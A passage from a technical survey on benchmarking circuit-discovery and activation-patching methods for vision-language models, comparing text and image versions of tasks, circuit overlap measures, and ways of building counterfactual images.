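In the arithmetic task, the image contains the same characters as the text. The text and image versions of the other tasks are less closely matched. In colour ordering, the text lists the colours from left to right, so the model only has to pick the third colour word. With the image, it has to find the objects and work out their order. In factual recall, the text gives the athlete's name, but to identify the athlete from the photograph, the model has to recognise the face.

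The easiest way to guarantee that the text and image versions of a task contain the same information is to turn the text into an image. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CrossMath*, pose identical problems as text, as an image or as both together, and supply four image styles that vary the border, background, font and colour. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, found that Qwen3 models did best on the text alone. The drop in accuracy when text is shown as an image varies widely. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), accuracy dropped by 31 points for one model and 0.3 for another. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports a loss on maths problems of 1 to 2 points for two small Qwen3-VL models and 6 points for GPT-5.

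Misreading explains only part of the loss. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) uses text extracted from the image as a control and finds that models can recover a problem's content and still reason worse when they work directly from the picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes the gap to models writing much shorter answers when given an image, often without step-by-step working. A benchmark that requires an immediate one-token answer in both versions avoids this difference, but it doesn't measure longer reasoning. *Reading, Not Thinking* also warns that rendering choices are critical confounds, which is a good reason to test several styles, as CrossMath does.

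Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) object in *SEAM* that tests that use pictures of text mainly measure symbol recognition. They instead use fields that have a standard notation in both text and images: chess positions as character strings or boards, molecules as strings or structural diagrams, music as letters or staves, and graphs as matrices or drawings. Software converts one form into the other, and either form alone is enough to answer the question. Their 3,200 multiple-choice items probably come closest to giving equal information in both forms without using pictures of text.

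Text tasks are harder to match with images when the images show scenes. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turns 1,319 school maths problems into 5,343 pictures that show the quantities instead of stating them. Of 34 models, 27 scored over 90% on the text problems, but the best score on the pictures was 59%. The maths is identical in both versions, but most of the difficulty in the picture version is in working out the problem from the pictures.

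For photographs, the text version can be written from the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) obtained scene descriptions that were written without seeing the question and covered both the relevant object and its surroundings. If a description left out the relevant fact, they added it in a short clause. This prevents a common flaw, in which the text version contains only the relevant sentence while the image version contains many distractions.

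### Can the model answer without the image?

A model can make a decent guess at "What sport does this athlete play?" without seeing the athlete. If it answers that way, patching the image tokens will correctly show no effect, and a benchmark that requires an effect will give a sound method a low score. Nikankin and colleagues removed obvious giveaways by hand, such as pictures of basketball players holding a basketball. Inspecting pictures can't show how much the question's wording gives away, so benchmark designers also have to run the questions without images. They should compare the model's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, which can be well above one divided by the number of options.

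Passing this test is not enough, as Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found with seven open VLMs in *Seeing without Looking*. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture, every model scored near chance without the image. They then blacked out the object's exact pixels in pictures that contained it. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was there 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. Some of this could come from the visible silhouette, but blacking out the whole box around the object lowered the figure only to 74%. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, although the right answer was always no.

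These models needed a picture, but the object in question often didn't have to be in it. A kitchen still looks like a place that would have a kettle after the kettle is removed. A matched task therefore needs a second test that removes only the fact in question and leaves the rest of the scene, and the text version should likewise delete only the relevant word. Removing an object cleanly from an image is itself difficult.

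Existing multimodal benchmarks are a risky source of items because models can sometimes answer them without the image. The university-level maths problems in *MathSight* (2025) come with diagrams, but strong models often did as well or better with the text alone. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a way to screen such collections by fitting a statistical model to the answers of many VLMs and estimating how far each item requires the image and the text together. The image version of a matched task puts the question in the text and the facts in the image, so answering it should require both, and any item with a low estimate should be removed.

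### What unequal accuracy does to a comparison

Accuracy on the five tasks, in percent, shows how far apart the two versions are.

| Model and version | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, text | 79.3 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, image | 70.9 | 67.6 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 92.6 |
| Pixtral, text | 49.3 | 25.7 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 98.3 |
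| Pixtral, image | 66.1 | 22.7 | 80.6 | 45.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3, text | 89.3 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemma-3, image | 73.4 | 87.5 | 46.0 | 66.5 | 92.6 |

On average, models score about 13 points higher on text than on images. Even in arithmetic, where the two versions contain the same characters, Qwen2-VL drops from 99.2% on text to 67.6% on images. Pixtral, however, counts better on images, scoring 66.1% against 49.3% on text. Under MIB's rule that a model must reach 75% on a task, only four of the 15 combinations of model and task would qualify in both versions.

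Unequal accuracy affects the methods' scores. Faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator is the gap between the full model's logit difference and the fully patched model's. Suppose these logit differences are 6 and −6 for the text version, but 1 and −1 for the image version, where the model is less confident. A change of 0.5 in the circuit's logit difference then moves faithfulness by 0.04 on text and by 0.25 on images. The same method's scores will vary more on images, so it will be harder to tell a better method from a worse one. This doesn't by itself favour either method, but it makes them more likely to swap ranks by chance.

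A worse problem is that a model with 67% accuracy may process the prompts it gets right differently from those it gets wrong. A circuit averaged over all the prompts may then describe neither process. If the model gets almost every prompt right in the text version, comparing text with images also partly compares successes with failures.

One remedy is to adjust the difficulty until accuracy is equal in both versions. Nikankin and colleagues did something similar within the image version, using four objects in the colour task because three were too easy and five cut accuracy sharply. To match arithmetic for Qwen2-VL, a researcher could use larger numbers in the text, but the two versions would then no longer contain the same facts. The added difficulty may also involve a different mechanism. For example, larger numbers might make the text harder by requiring more carrying, when the model's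 difficulty with the image was reading it. The adjustment would also have to differ by model, since Pixtral needs easier lists for counting while Gemma-3 needs easier pictures.

Another option is to keep only the items that the model solves in both versions. Lyu and colleagues did this for ten VLMs, which left between 471 and 973 of the 1,000 items for each combination of model and subject. Both versions still test the same facts, but the sample is no longer representative. For Qwen2-VL's arithmetic, this filter would keep about two-thirds of the items. Nearly all the dropped items would be ones the model fails as images, so the sample would favour the sums that are easiest to read. For Pixtral's counting, the filter could keep from 15% to 49% of items, depending on how much the items solved as text overlap with those solved as images.

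The items a model solves as text and as images may overlap less than one would hope. On SEAM, GPT-5 scored 80.4% with text and 63.2% with images, and gave the same answer to both versions of 62.7% of items. If its successes in the two versions were independent and its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, its answers would match on about 53% of items. The items solved in both versions also differ between models, and requiring items that every model solves shrinks the set further. All ten VLMs solved only 544 of Lyu and colleagues' 1,000 questions about photographs.

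Even when a model is equally accurate on the text and image versions of a task, its answers may be easier to disrupt in one version. Lyu and colleagues started each model's reasoning with a false statement about the scene, such as a wrong colour. On photograph items that the models had solved in both versions, the models recovered the right answer 86% of the time when the evidence was text and 50% of the time when it was the image. A patch that perturbs the model could have unequal effects for the same reason.

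A benchmark can also include a few tasks that are easier as images, so that the image version is not always the harder one. Singh and colleagues wrote one in which the model counts rectangles and trapeziums. The image version shows the shapes, and the text version gives the coordinates of their edges in shuffled order. This text version is so hard for models that researchers would need to simplify it before looking for the circuits models use to solve it.

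Each of these remedies has drawbacks. It is probably safest to score the methods both on all items and on the jointly solved ones, and to break the results down by the full model's logit difference. If the methods rank the same way throughout, difficulty is unlikely to explain the ranking.

### Measuring how much two circuits overlap

To compare the text and image circuits, Nikankin and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. They then corrected for chance:

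$$\mathrm{NIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}$ is the overlap between two random sets of components with the same sizes as the circuits. The correction is necessary because large sets overlap by accident. If one set contains a share $p$ of all components and the other a share $q$, the expected overlap is roughly

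$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If one random circuit contains 2% of the components and another contains 8%, their expected IoU is about 0.02. If each contains 20%, it is 0.11. An observed IoU of 0.11 would therefore be evidence of sharing only in the first case. MLP neurons also vastly outnumber attention heads, so Nikankin and colleagues calculated the overlap for each type separately and averaged the two.

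The 18% overlap mentioned earlier is the average of this normalised measure, which was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. The low figure for the query is surprising because the words there are identical in both versions of the task.

These percentages are easy to misread. An IoU of 0.18 between two circuits of equal size means that about 31% of each circuit's components are also in the other. The formula also treats 1 as the highest possible value, which circuits of unequal size can't reach. Gemma-3's counting circuits contain 5% of components for text and 20% for images, so even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their IoU would be 0.25. (The cap at the query positions may be higher, if the circuits are closer in size there.)

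The average circuit sizes given earlier, 7% for text and 15% for images, are a little uncertain, because the individual circuits that Nikankin and colleagues list average about 5% and 13%. Seven of the 15 image circuits are exactly 20% in size, and two of those have a faithfulness above 0.9, well past the 0.8 threshold. Nikankin and colleagues describe testing every whole percentage, but this pattern suggests a coarser search, which might have missed smaller circuits that met the threshold.

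A more serious question is how much overlap to expect between two circuits for the *same* version of a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures how much circuits change when researchers resample the data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the circuits that EAP-IG finds on resampled data as significantly different. It also finds that different templates for the same text task activate distinct circuits. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked at one kind of attention head and found that 73% of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples.

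The random baseline may also be too low. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six text tasks. Circuits for different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56 under EAP-IG, largely because the same MLP blocks appeared in all of them. The circuits that two discovery methods found for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23. When circuits were made of single neurons, those for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two tasks taken from one exam dataset.

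None of these figures covers the same units and positions as the 18%, so comparing them with it can't show whether 18% is low. A benchmark could settle this by measuring two reference points with the same method it uses for the text-image overlap. The overlap between circuits from two halves of the text prompts would be a realistic maximum, and the overlap between circuits for unrelated text tasks would be a realistic minimum. If these were 45% and 10%, for example, a text-image overlap of 18% would be about a quarter of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

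### Swapping parts of circuits

Two circuits can use different components to do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the query part of the text circuit with that of the image circuit and measured faithfulness on the text task. They did the same in the other direction, then repeated the test for the data and generation parts. On their scale, 0 means the replacement part did no better than the same number of random components, and 1 means it did as well as the original.

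Faithfulness stayed high after swaps at the query and generation positions but fell to the random baseline after swaps at the data positions. So the model seems to process the question and produce the answer in interchangeable ways despite the low overlap, while it processes words and image patches quite differently. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the data swap was cruder. Nikankin and colleagues had no way to match patches to words, so they made each borrowed component active at every data position.

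A benchmark therefore can't use a circuit found in the text version of a task as the answer key for the image version. A method that finds different components for the two versions could be right about both.

In later layers, the activations at the image tokens become more similar to those for the equivalent text, but by then the model has moved much of the information to later token positions. Nikankin and colleagues tried to address this with back-patching. They ran the model once, copied the image-token activations from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run, giving the model more layers in which to use them. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text.

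The gains were uneven. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, about a quarter of the total improvement, while Qwen2-VL gained 0.3 points on factual recall. Each figure is the best result from a search over hundreds of layer combinations, so the gain on new prompts would probably be smaller. The extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, because back-patching the text prompts in the same way helped less in about 79% of cases. Accuracy also rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points on an ordinary set of 3,000 visual questions.

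If image information takes more layers than text to reach a usable form, then patching layer 10 in both the text and image versions compares different stages of processing. A benchmark should scan all the layers in each version and not assume that the same layer number corresponds to the same stage.

### Matching a text-only model with a vision-only model

Giving both versions of the task to one VLM keeps the decoder's weights constant, so researchers can compare the versions component by component. But this can't show how well a method works on an image classifier. Testing that requires giving the text version to a language model and the image version to a separate vision model, which is a much looser match.

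The classifier can't take a question as input, so the researcher has to train a classification head whose classes are the possible answers. For shape counting, Singh and colleagues trained nine-class probes for counts from zero to eight, with separate probes for rectangles and trapeziums. A head on a ViT could take the same form, but it would answer only the question it was trained on, so counting bananas and counting cups would require two heads.

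The language model should get a similar head and no written question. Otherwise it must also interpret the question, and some of the components that a method finds will serve that purpose. The head should also be simple, since a large one on a frozen network could do the counting itself, like an overly flexible probe. Fine-tuning the whole network, as Huang and Chang did with their ViT, avoids this problem but changes the network under study. A useful control is to train the same head on a network with random weights, as Singh and colleagues did for their probes on language decoders. If that head also scores well, the task is too easy to reveal much about what the trained network learned.

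A ViT has no query positions, and its class token is the closest equivalent to a generation position. Its attention heads have no counterparts in the language model, so circuit overlap between the two models has no meaning. Researchers can still compare how methods rank on each model, but the models will differ in size, training data and accuracy as well as input type. One pair of models isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

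A series of closer comparisons could show at which step the ranking of interpretability methods changes, if it changes. Researchers could rank the methods on four setups: the original language model, a VLM built from it and given text, the same VLM given images, and the VLM's image encoder alone, fitted with a classification head and given the same images. The first two setups differ in training but share an architecture and input. Singh and colleagues compared pairs of this kind, such as Mistral Nemo and Pixtral, on the text version of their task and found that vision training brought essentially no benefit.

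## Making a counterfactual image

Replacing "Mary" with "John" gives a counterfactual sentence about as ordinary as the original. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls this symmetric token replacement and recommends it whenever a suitable replacement exists.

Most images don't allow such a swap. A car's colour may also be reflected in a puddle or a shop window. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a study of VLMs that see objects in altered colours, intervenes at every token position because the visual information is spread over hundreds of image tokens. An edit large enough to change the fact may also leave smeared edges or odd lighting, and the model may react to those instead.

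Patching detects only components that respond to a difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them can find components that respond to which person it is, but not components that respond to the person being a political leader, since both are. If two images differ in colour, background and sharpness, patching finds components that respond to any of the three, but the results don't show which difference each component responds to.

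### Gaussian noise on the embeddings

The easiest method is to add random noise to the image's embeddings until the model can no longer answer. The experimenter then restores clean activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. This works on any image and doesn't require a second one, but it isolates very little because it picks out any component that uses any information from the image. Noise also doesn't provide a counterfactual answer, so the experimenter has to choose the wrong answer for the logit difference some other way.

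Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the first causal tracing tool for a VLM. Their model, BLIP, has an image encoder, a question encoder that reads the image through cross-attention, and an answer decoder. They multiplied all 577 patch embeddings by random noise and restored single states in the question encoder or the decoder. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the model's output but weak enough that restoring a single state can repair it, so they tested noise levels from 0.1 to 30 on 200 images and chose 5.

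On questions about colour, which BLIP answered with 80% accuracy, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had a large effect. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that also matter. The corruption may also have contributed, because a state restored in an early layer still passes through later layers that read the noised image again.

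Experiments on text give good reason to distrust noise as a way of corrupting inputs. Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement in GPT-2 XL, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads.

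Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. The heads that copy the right name into the answer normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct their attention recovered the whole logit difference under replacement but only about half of it under noise. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Their evidence on the mechanism comes from one small model, and they call it tentative.

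The noise level is another weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can sometimes still recover the right answer when the noise is just below the usual level. Researchers still use noise, however. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* sets the level high enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

### A matched pair of photographs

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs from the first in one labelled respect. For example, a photograph of a puppy lying on grass is paired with one of a goat lying on grass. Their pipeline, NOTICE, takes pairs from three existing datasets and turns each pair into a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They ran it on BLIP and on LLaVA-1.5, an adapter VLM.

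| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object, such as a modern or ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

Answers had to match exactly, including capitalisation and verb form, which probably explains why some scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. For BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues patched only items that the model answered correctly, 500 per task. BLIP answers one in six SVO-Probes items correctly, so its patching results on that benchmark cover only items from that sixth.

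Patching with matched pairs identified the middle MLP layers as important in both models, whereas patching with noise identified only the last ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this as evidence for using pairs, partly because earlier work on language models had also found middle layers important. That earlier work gives less support than it seems to, because one of the main results they cite is a peak found with Gaussian noise, which nearly disappeared when Zhang and Nanda switched to token replacement. There is good evidence that pairs and noise give different results, but it doesn't establish which is right.

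Matched photographs look natural because they are real, but they differ in more than their subject. The puppy and the goat, for example, lie on different grass. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are robust to such variation. But the VLMs that Lan and colleagues tested often reported an object after its pixels had been removed, so backgrounds can influence the answer.

The text and image corruptions in NOTICE also differ in whether a right answer remains. The text corruption replaces both answer options with two wrong ones from another question. When the goat replaces the puppy in the image, "goat" is still one of the options and becomes the right answer.

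Golovanevsky and colleagues then looked for attention heads with large effects across all three tasks and judged their jobs from attention maps. In BLIP they found three:

- **Object detection.** Head 0 in layer 3 links a word to the patches that show the object. For emotions it attends to the mouth.
- **Object suppression.** Head 3 in layer 5 attends away from the named object, except on faces, where it reduces attention to outliers.
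- **Outlier suppression.** Head 11 in layer 0 reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive very high attention.

In LLaVA, all the heads that mattered for both image and text corruption did outlier suppression. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention, unlike self-attention, ties words to image regions. However, they patched the token for the correct answer in BLIP, and patching that token in LLaVA had almost no effect (at most 0.016 in average logit difference). In LLaVA they instead patched the marker that opens the model's reply, where some heads reached 0.4. This change of position may partly explain why the heads' functions differ between the models, because the reply marker doesn't name any object.

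### Editing one attribute

Changing an attribute within one image keeps the background fixed. Du and colleagues' red-to-blue recolouring, described earlier, isolates colour well this way, but few other attributes are as easy to change without redrawing the object.

Computer-drawn images avoid the problem of artefacts. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, drew coloured shapes on a white grid and changed only the shape, only its position, or only its relation to a second shape. The control is nearly perfect, but a model may handle such pictures differently from photographs. For photographs, they mirrored the image and swapped "left" and "right" in the answer. Mirroring needs no retouching, but it moves everything in the scene, reverses any writing, and helps only with questions about left and right.

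*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) avoids the need for a second image by changing only the prompt. The picture shows an object in an unusual colour, and the prompt should lead the model to answer either from the picture or from what it knows about such objects. Any artefacts in the image are therefore the same in both runs. The contrast isolates the components that choose between the picture and prior knowledge, but it would miss components that register colour regardless of the prompt.

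### Segmenting and inpainting

Inpainting erases a region of an image and has a generative model fill it in. It can change objects and relations as well as colours. Researchers have used it to find circuits in ViTs. Golovanevsky and colleagues tried it with Stable Diffusion and got patching patterns much like those from real pairs, but some images deviated badly from the original, and simple words like "grass" gave better results than "meadow".

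*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) made this more precise. GPT-4o first changes one element of a yes/no question, such as "wood" to "metal" in "Is the chair made of wood?" A segmentation model then outlines the relevant region, and an inpainting model redraws only that region. Wang and colleagues inspected the edits and discarded about 10% because they had failed or changed the image outside the region. The 12,647 questions cover attributes (colour, material), objects (animals, vehicles, indoor items) and relations (positions, actions).

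The table shows how much each kind of change disturbs an image, measured by the cosine similarity between the original and altered versions in LLaVA's image encoder. A similarity of 1 means no change.

| Change to the image | Colour questions | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenting and inpainting | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mild noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Heavy noise | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
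| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Redrawing the whole image | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Inpainting changes the image least. Masking, which many input attribution metrics also use, changes it a great deal. But a high similarity score shows only that the image changed little, not that the edit succeeded. An edit that failed completely would score close to 1, and mild noise scores nearly as high as inpainting.

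Wang and colleagues kept a pair only if the model answered correctly for the original image and gave a different answer for the edited one. This filter is weak for yes/no questions. If the question is "Is there a dog in this picture?", replacing the dog with either a convincing cat or an unrecognisable smear would change the answer from "yes" to "no". A question such as "What colour is the car?" is a better test, because an artefact is unlikely to make the model answer "blue".

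Patching with these edits suggested that LLaVA and InstructBLIP link objects to the text in roughly layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. The size of the edits may have contributed to this apparent order, because replacing an object can change much more of the picture than recolouring it.

Wang and colleagues also masked heads on the original images to find which ones help or hurt the answer, so these results don't depend on the edits. Helpful heads tended to differ between attributes, objects and relations, while harmful ones often recurred across all three. Rescaling these heads raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5% on the data used to choose them, and by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the three parts of POPE.

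### When the corruption changes the conclusion

Salazar and colleagues show most clearly that the choice of corruption can reverse a finding. They asked whether Qwen3-VL-4B reads the answer directly from the image tokens or first moves it to the question tokens. In the paired test, they ran the model on one image and replaced the question-token activations, at every layer, with those from a run on the counterfactual image. When the model had to name an object, the answer followed the image tokens in 100% of drawn pairs and 97% of photographs. For spatial relations, the answer followed the question tokens in 98% of drawn pairs and 91% of photographs.

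They then gave the model pure noise as its image and inserted the question-token activations from a run on the real image. The model named the object for 100% of drawn images and 82% of photographs. This would imply that the model names objects using information in the question tokens, the opposite of the paired result.

Both results are correct. In the paired test, the image tokens hold a competing answer, so the test shows which source the model normally uses. Noise supplies no competing answer, so that test shows what the model can fall back on. Replacing the noise with a black image gave similar results (100% and 92%). Two corruptions can therefore agree because they share a limitation, in this case the lack of a competing answer.

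When asked where an object was, the model relied on the image tokens for drawn shapes but mostly on the question tokens for photographs. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question tokens to name objects. NOTICE lists the possible answers in every question, so its results may not apply to open-ended questions.

### Matching the damage

Corruptions are easier to compare when they lower accuracy by the same amount. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) blurred, darkened or added noise to images until each of seven VLMs lost about 15 points of accuracy. They selected items that a model answered correctly from the clean image and wrongly from the degraded one. They then restored the clean image-token states at one decoder layer at a time.

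On the MMBench question set, restoring all the image tokens repaired 92–100% of these answers at the first layer tested and 0–2% at the last. Bhutani and colleagues define the repair limit as the depth at which recovery falls below half of its value at the decoder's input. They interpolate between layers, so the limits are not whole numbers.

| Model | Decoder layers | Repair limit | Share of depth |
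|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Idefics3 | 32 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Mistral 3.1 | 40 | 15.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 13.0 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 | 48 | 26.4 | 55% |

The type of degradation made little difference. Within any one model, the limits for blur, noise and low light differed by at most 1.44 layers on MMBench and 1.10 on GQA, another set of visual questions. This is encouraging for benchmarks, but all three degradations hide evidence without replacing it with a different fact. Salazar and colleagues' results suggest that a true counterfactual could still give a different result from all three.

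Bhutani and colleagues also measured how many tokens must be restored to repair an answer. They ranked the tokens by attribution patching and restored the highest-ranked ones inside the image encoder. In the four tested models that have an image encoder, restoring 12 to 23 tokens recovered half as many answers as restoring every token, compared with 89 to 200 tokens in random order. So a small set of tokens is often enough to recover the answer, even though the evidence is spread widely. However, the ranking requires a clean copy of the image, and restoring every token repaired only 14–20% of all items, because most answers were either still right after the degradation or already wrong before it.

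A plain grey image can help predict the repair limit. Bhutani and colleagues inserted grey-image states into clean runs and found the layer from which half of the image-dependent answers survived. They then added the average lag from six models to this layer to predict the seventh model's repair limit. On MMBench, the average error was 1.5 layers, compared with 3.7 when they assumed the same relative depth in every model. The lag method was also more accurate on GQA, but not when they defined the limit by a quarter of full recovery instead of half.

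One of their controls shows that two seemingly different experiments are the same intervention. Inserting degraded image states into a clean run leaves degraded image tokens and clean question tokens, and so does inserting clean question states into a degraded run. A benchmark that treated the two experiments as independent confirmation would count one result twice.

The study covers only multiple-choice questions and artificially damaged images. A related grey-image test used real photographs taken in the dark, which have no clean version. It placed the point where the model stops depending on the image tokens more than two layers earlier than the test on ordinary images did.

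### What a benchmark should require

If a benchmark corrupts text by replacing words but corrupts images by adding noise, a method might find a sharp peak for images and a flat curve for text. Zhang and Nanda saw a similar contrast within a single text model by changing only the corruption. The benchmark's result might therefore be due to the different corruptions rather than to any difference between images and text.

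The remedy is to use both kinds of corruption on both kinds of input, then compare noised text with noised images and replaced words with edited images. The noise levels should cause equal drops in accuracy, as in Bhutani and colleagues' design. This takes a lot of computing time, since a single NOTICE patching experiment on LLaVA took 90 to 96 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Each counterfactual pair should also pass four checks:

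1. **The answer changes.** The model should give the specific new answer, not merely stop giving the old one.
2. **Other content stays.** Questions about the unedited parts of the image should get the same answers as before.
3. **The edited image looks natural to the model.** A useful control is to run the same editing tool without changing the fact, for example by erasing a red car and painting a red car back. If this alone shifts the answer or produces a large patching effect, the model is reacting to the tool.
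4. **At least two corruption types agree.** They should work in different ways, such as an inpainted edit and a matched photograph. Agreement between noise and a black image is much weaker support, because both simply remove the evidence.

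## Choosing which tokens and components to patch

Once the experimenter has a pair of inputs, they choose which activations to swap. This means choosing a layer, one or more token positions, and either the whole residual state at those positions or the output of a single attention head or MLP block. Different choices can give opposite results on the same model and images, so a benchmark has to either fix the choice in advance or test all the options.

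### Layer, position and component

Choosing a position without also choosing a layer makes little sense, because information moves between positions as it passes through the network. In Che and colleagues' counting experiments, patching the image tokens had much less effect once the count had moved to the last prompt token. Prompt order also matters, because if each position can attend only to earlier ones, the representations of words before the image contain no information from it.

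The handover is gradual. In Bhutani and colleagues' experiments with damaged images, restoring either the image tokens or the tokens after them is alone enough to repair most of the answers within a band of layers about 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 (8.7 to 10.0) and 4.4 layers wide in Gemma 4 (22.0 to 26.4). An experimenter who patched only one group inside this band could easily conclude that the other didn't matter.

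The depth at which the handover appears also depends on the measure. By patching Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, Bhutani and colleagues located it at around layers 12 to 14. *Process-then-Retrieve*, which relies partly on the similarity between image and text representations, reports significant alignment only in the final layers. Both results could be right, because one representation can influence another without being similar to it.

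The component patched determines what the patch tests. The residual state at a position contains everything earlier layers have written there, so swapping it tests whether the information has reached that position, while swapping one head's output tests whether that head moved it there.

When several components do the same job, restoring one alone makes it look too important, and removing one alone makes it look too unimportant. Liu, Zhong and colleagues, in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, restored groups of related components and found that the joint effect averaged only 32% of the sum of the individual effects. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, removed 21 heads from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. For 85.5% of the answers that changed, removing any one of those heads alone would not have changed the answer.

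### How the architecture changes the interface

Liu and colleagues wrote adapters for four VLM families to handle where the image tokens sit, which kind of attention the layers use, and how the model combines the image with the text. The rest of the code was the same for all five models and scored each attention block and each MLP block as a unit.

| Model | How the image reaches the decoder | Where to patch image information |
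|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, InternVL3 8B and 14B | A small MLP projects encoder outputs into the token sequence | Image positions, at any layer |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Image tokens join the sequence, and DeepStack adds features in the first layers | Image positions, with extra care in layers 0 to 2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 8 of 40 layers read image features through cross-attention | The image features, or the outputs of those 8 layers |

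Liu and colleagues treat direct concatenation, projection and an MLP bridge as different ways of integrating the image. For a patch inside the decoder, however, they are nearly the same, because all three put the image at known positions in the sequence. Llama-3.2-Vision differs more because it uses cross-attention. If an experimenter replaces all of its text states at layer 10, later cross-attention layers will still read the original image. Consistent with this, the component that most strongly supported correct answers in this model was one of its cross-attention layers.

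DeepStack causes a similar leak in Qwen3-VL. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes patching this model on videos with shuffled frames. The patch replaces the input to a layer, but DeepStack adds more image features inside layers 0, 1 and 2, after the patch, so patching layer 0 alone lets the shuffled features back in at the next two layers. Noise added only at the input could have the same problem, although Liu and colleagues' noise still reduced accuracy to about chance.

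A site that works in one model may not work in another. Liu and colleagues compared effects across models layer by layer, after adjusting for depth, and found no correlation stronger than 0.33, positive or negative. The two InternVL3 models were no more alike than models from different families.

### Two studies of the blue banana

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether patching the last token works in VLMs, although both used the same dataset of pictures of everyday objects in unusual colours.

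In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues asked nine VLMs for an object's colour in two runs, one with an image of a blue banana and the other with an ordinary yellow one. They copied hidden states from the yellow run into the blue run and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". With 100 items per model, copying only the last token's hidden states changed 0–1% of answers in this way, while copying those at every position changed 60–84%.

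They used the logit lens to choose the layer. This method applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to see which word scores highest. In each model, they patched near the estimated crossover layer, where the colour in the image begins to score higher than the usual colour at the last token.

Lietzow and colleagues used the blue image in both runs, but asked what colour the object was "here" in one and "usually" in the other. They patched only the last token in each of five VLMs. For each model, they used the items for which both prompts produced their expected answers, which ranged from 73 to 212 items. The table gives the first layer, counting from 0, at which swapping the last token's residual state changed at least half of the answers.

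| Model | Layers | From the "here" run into the "usually" run | From the "usually" run into the "here" run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

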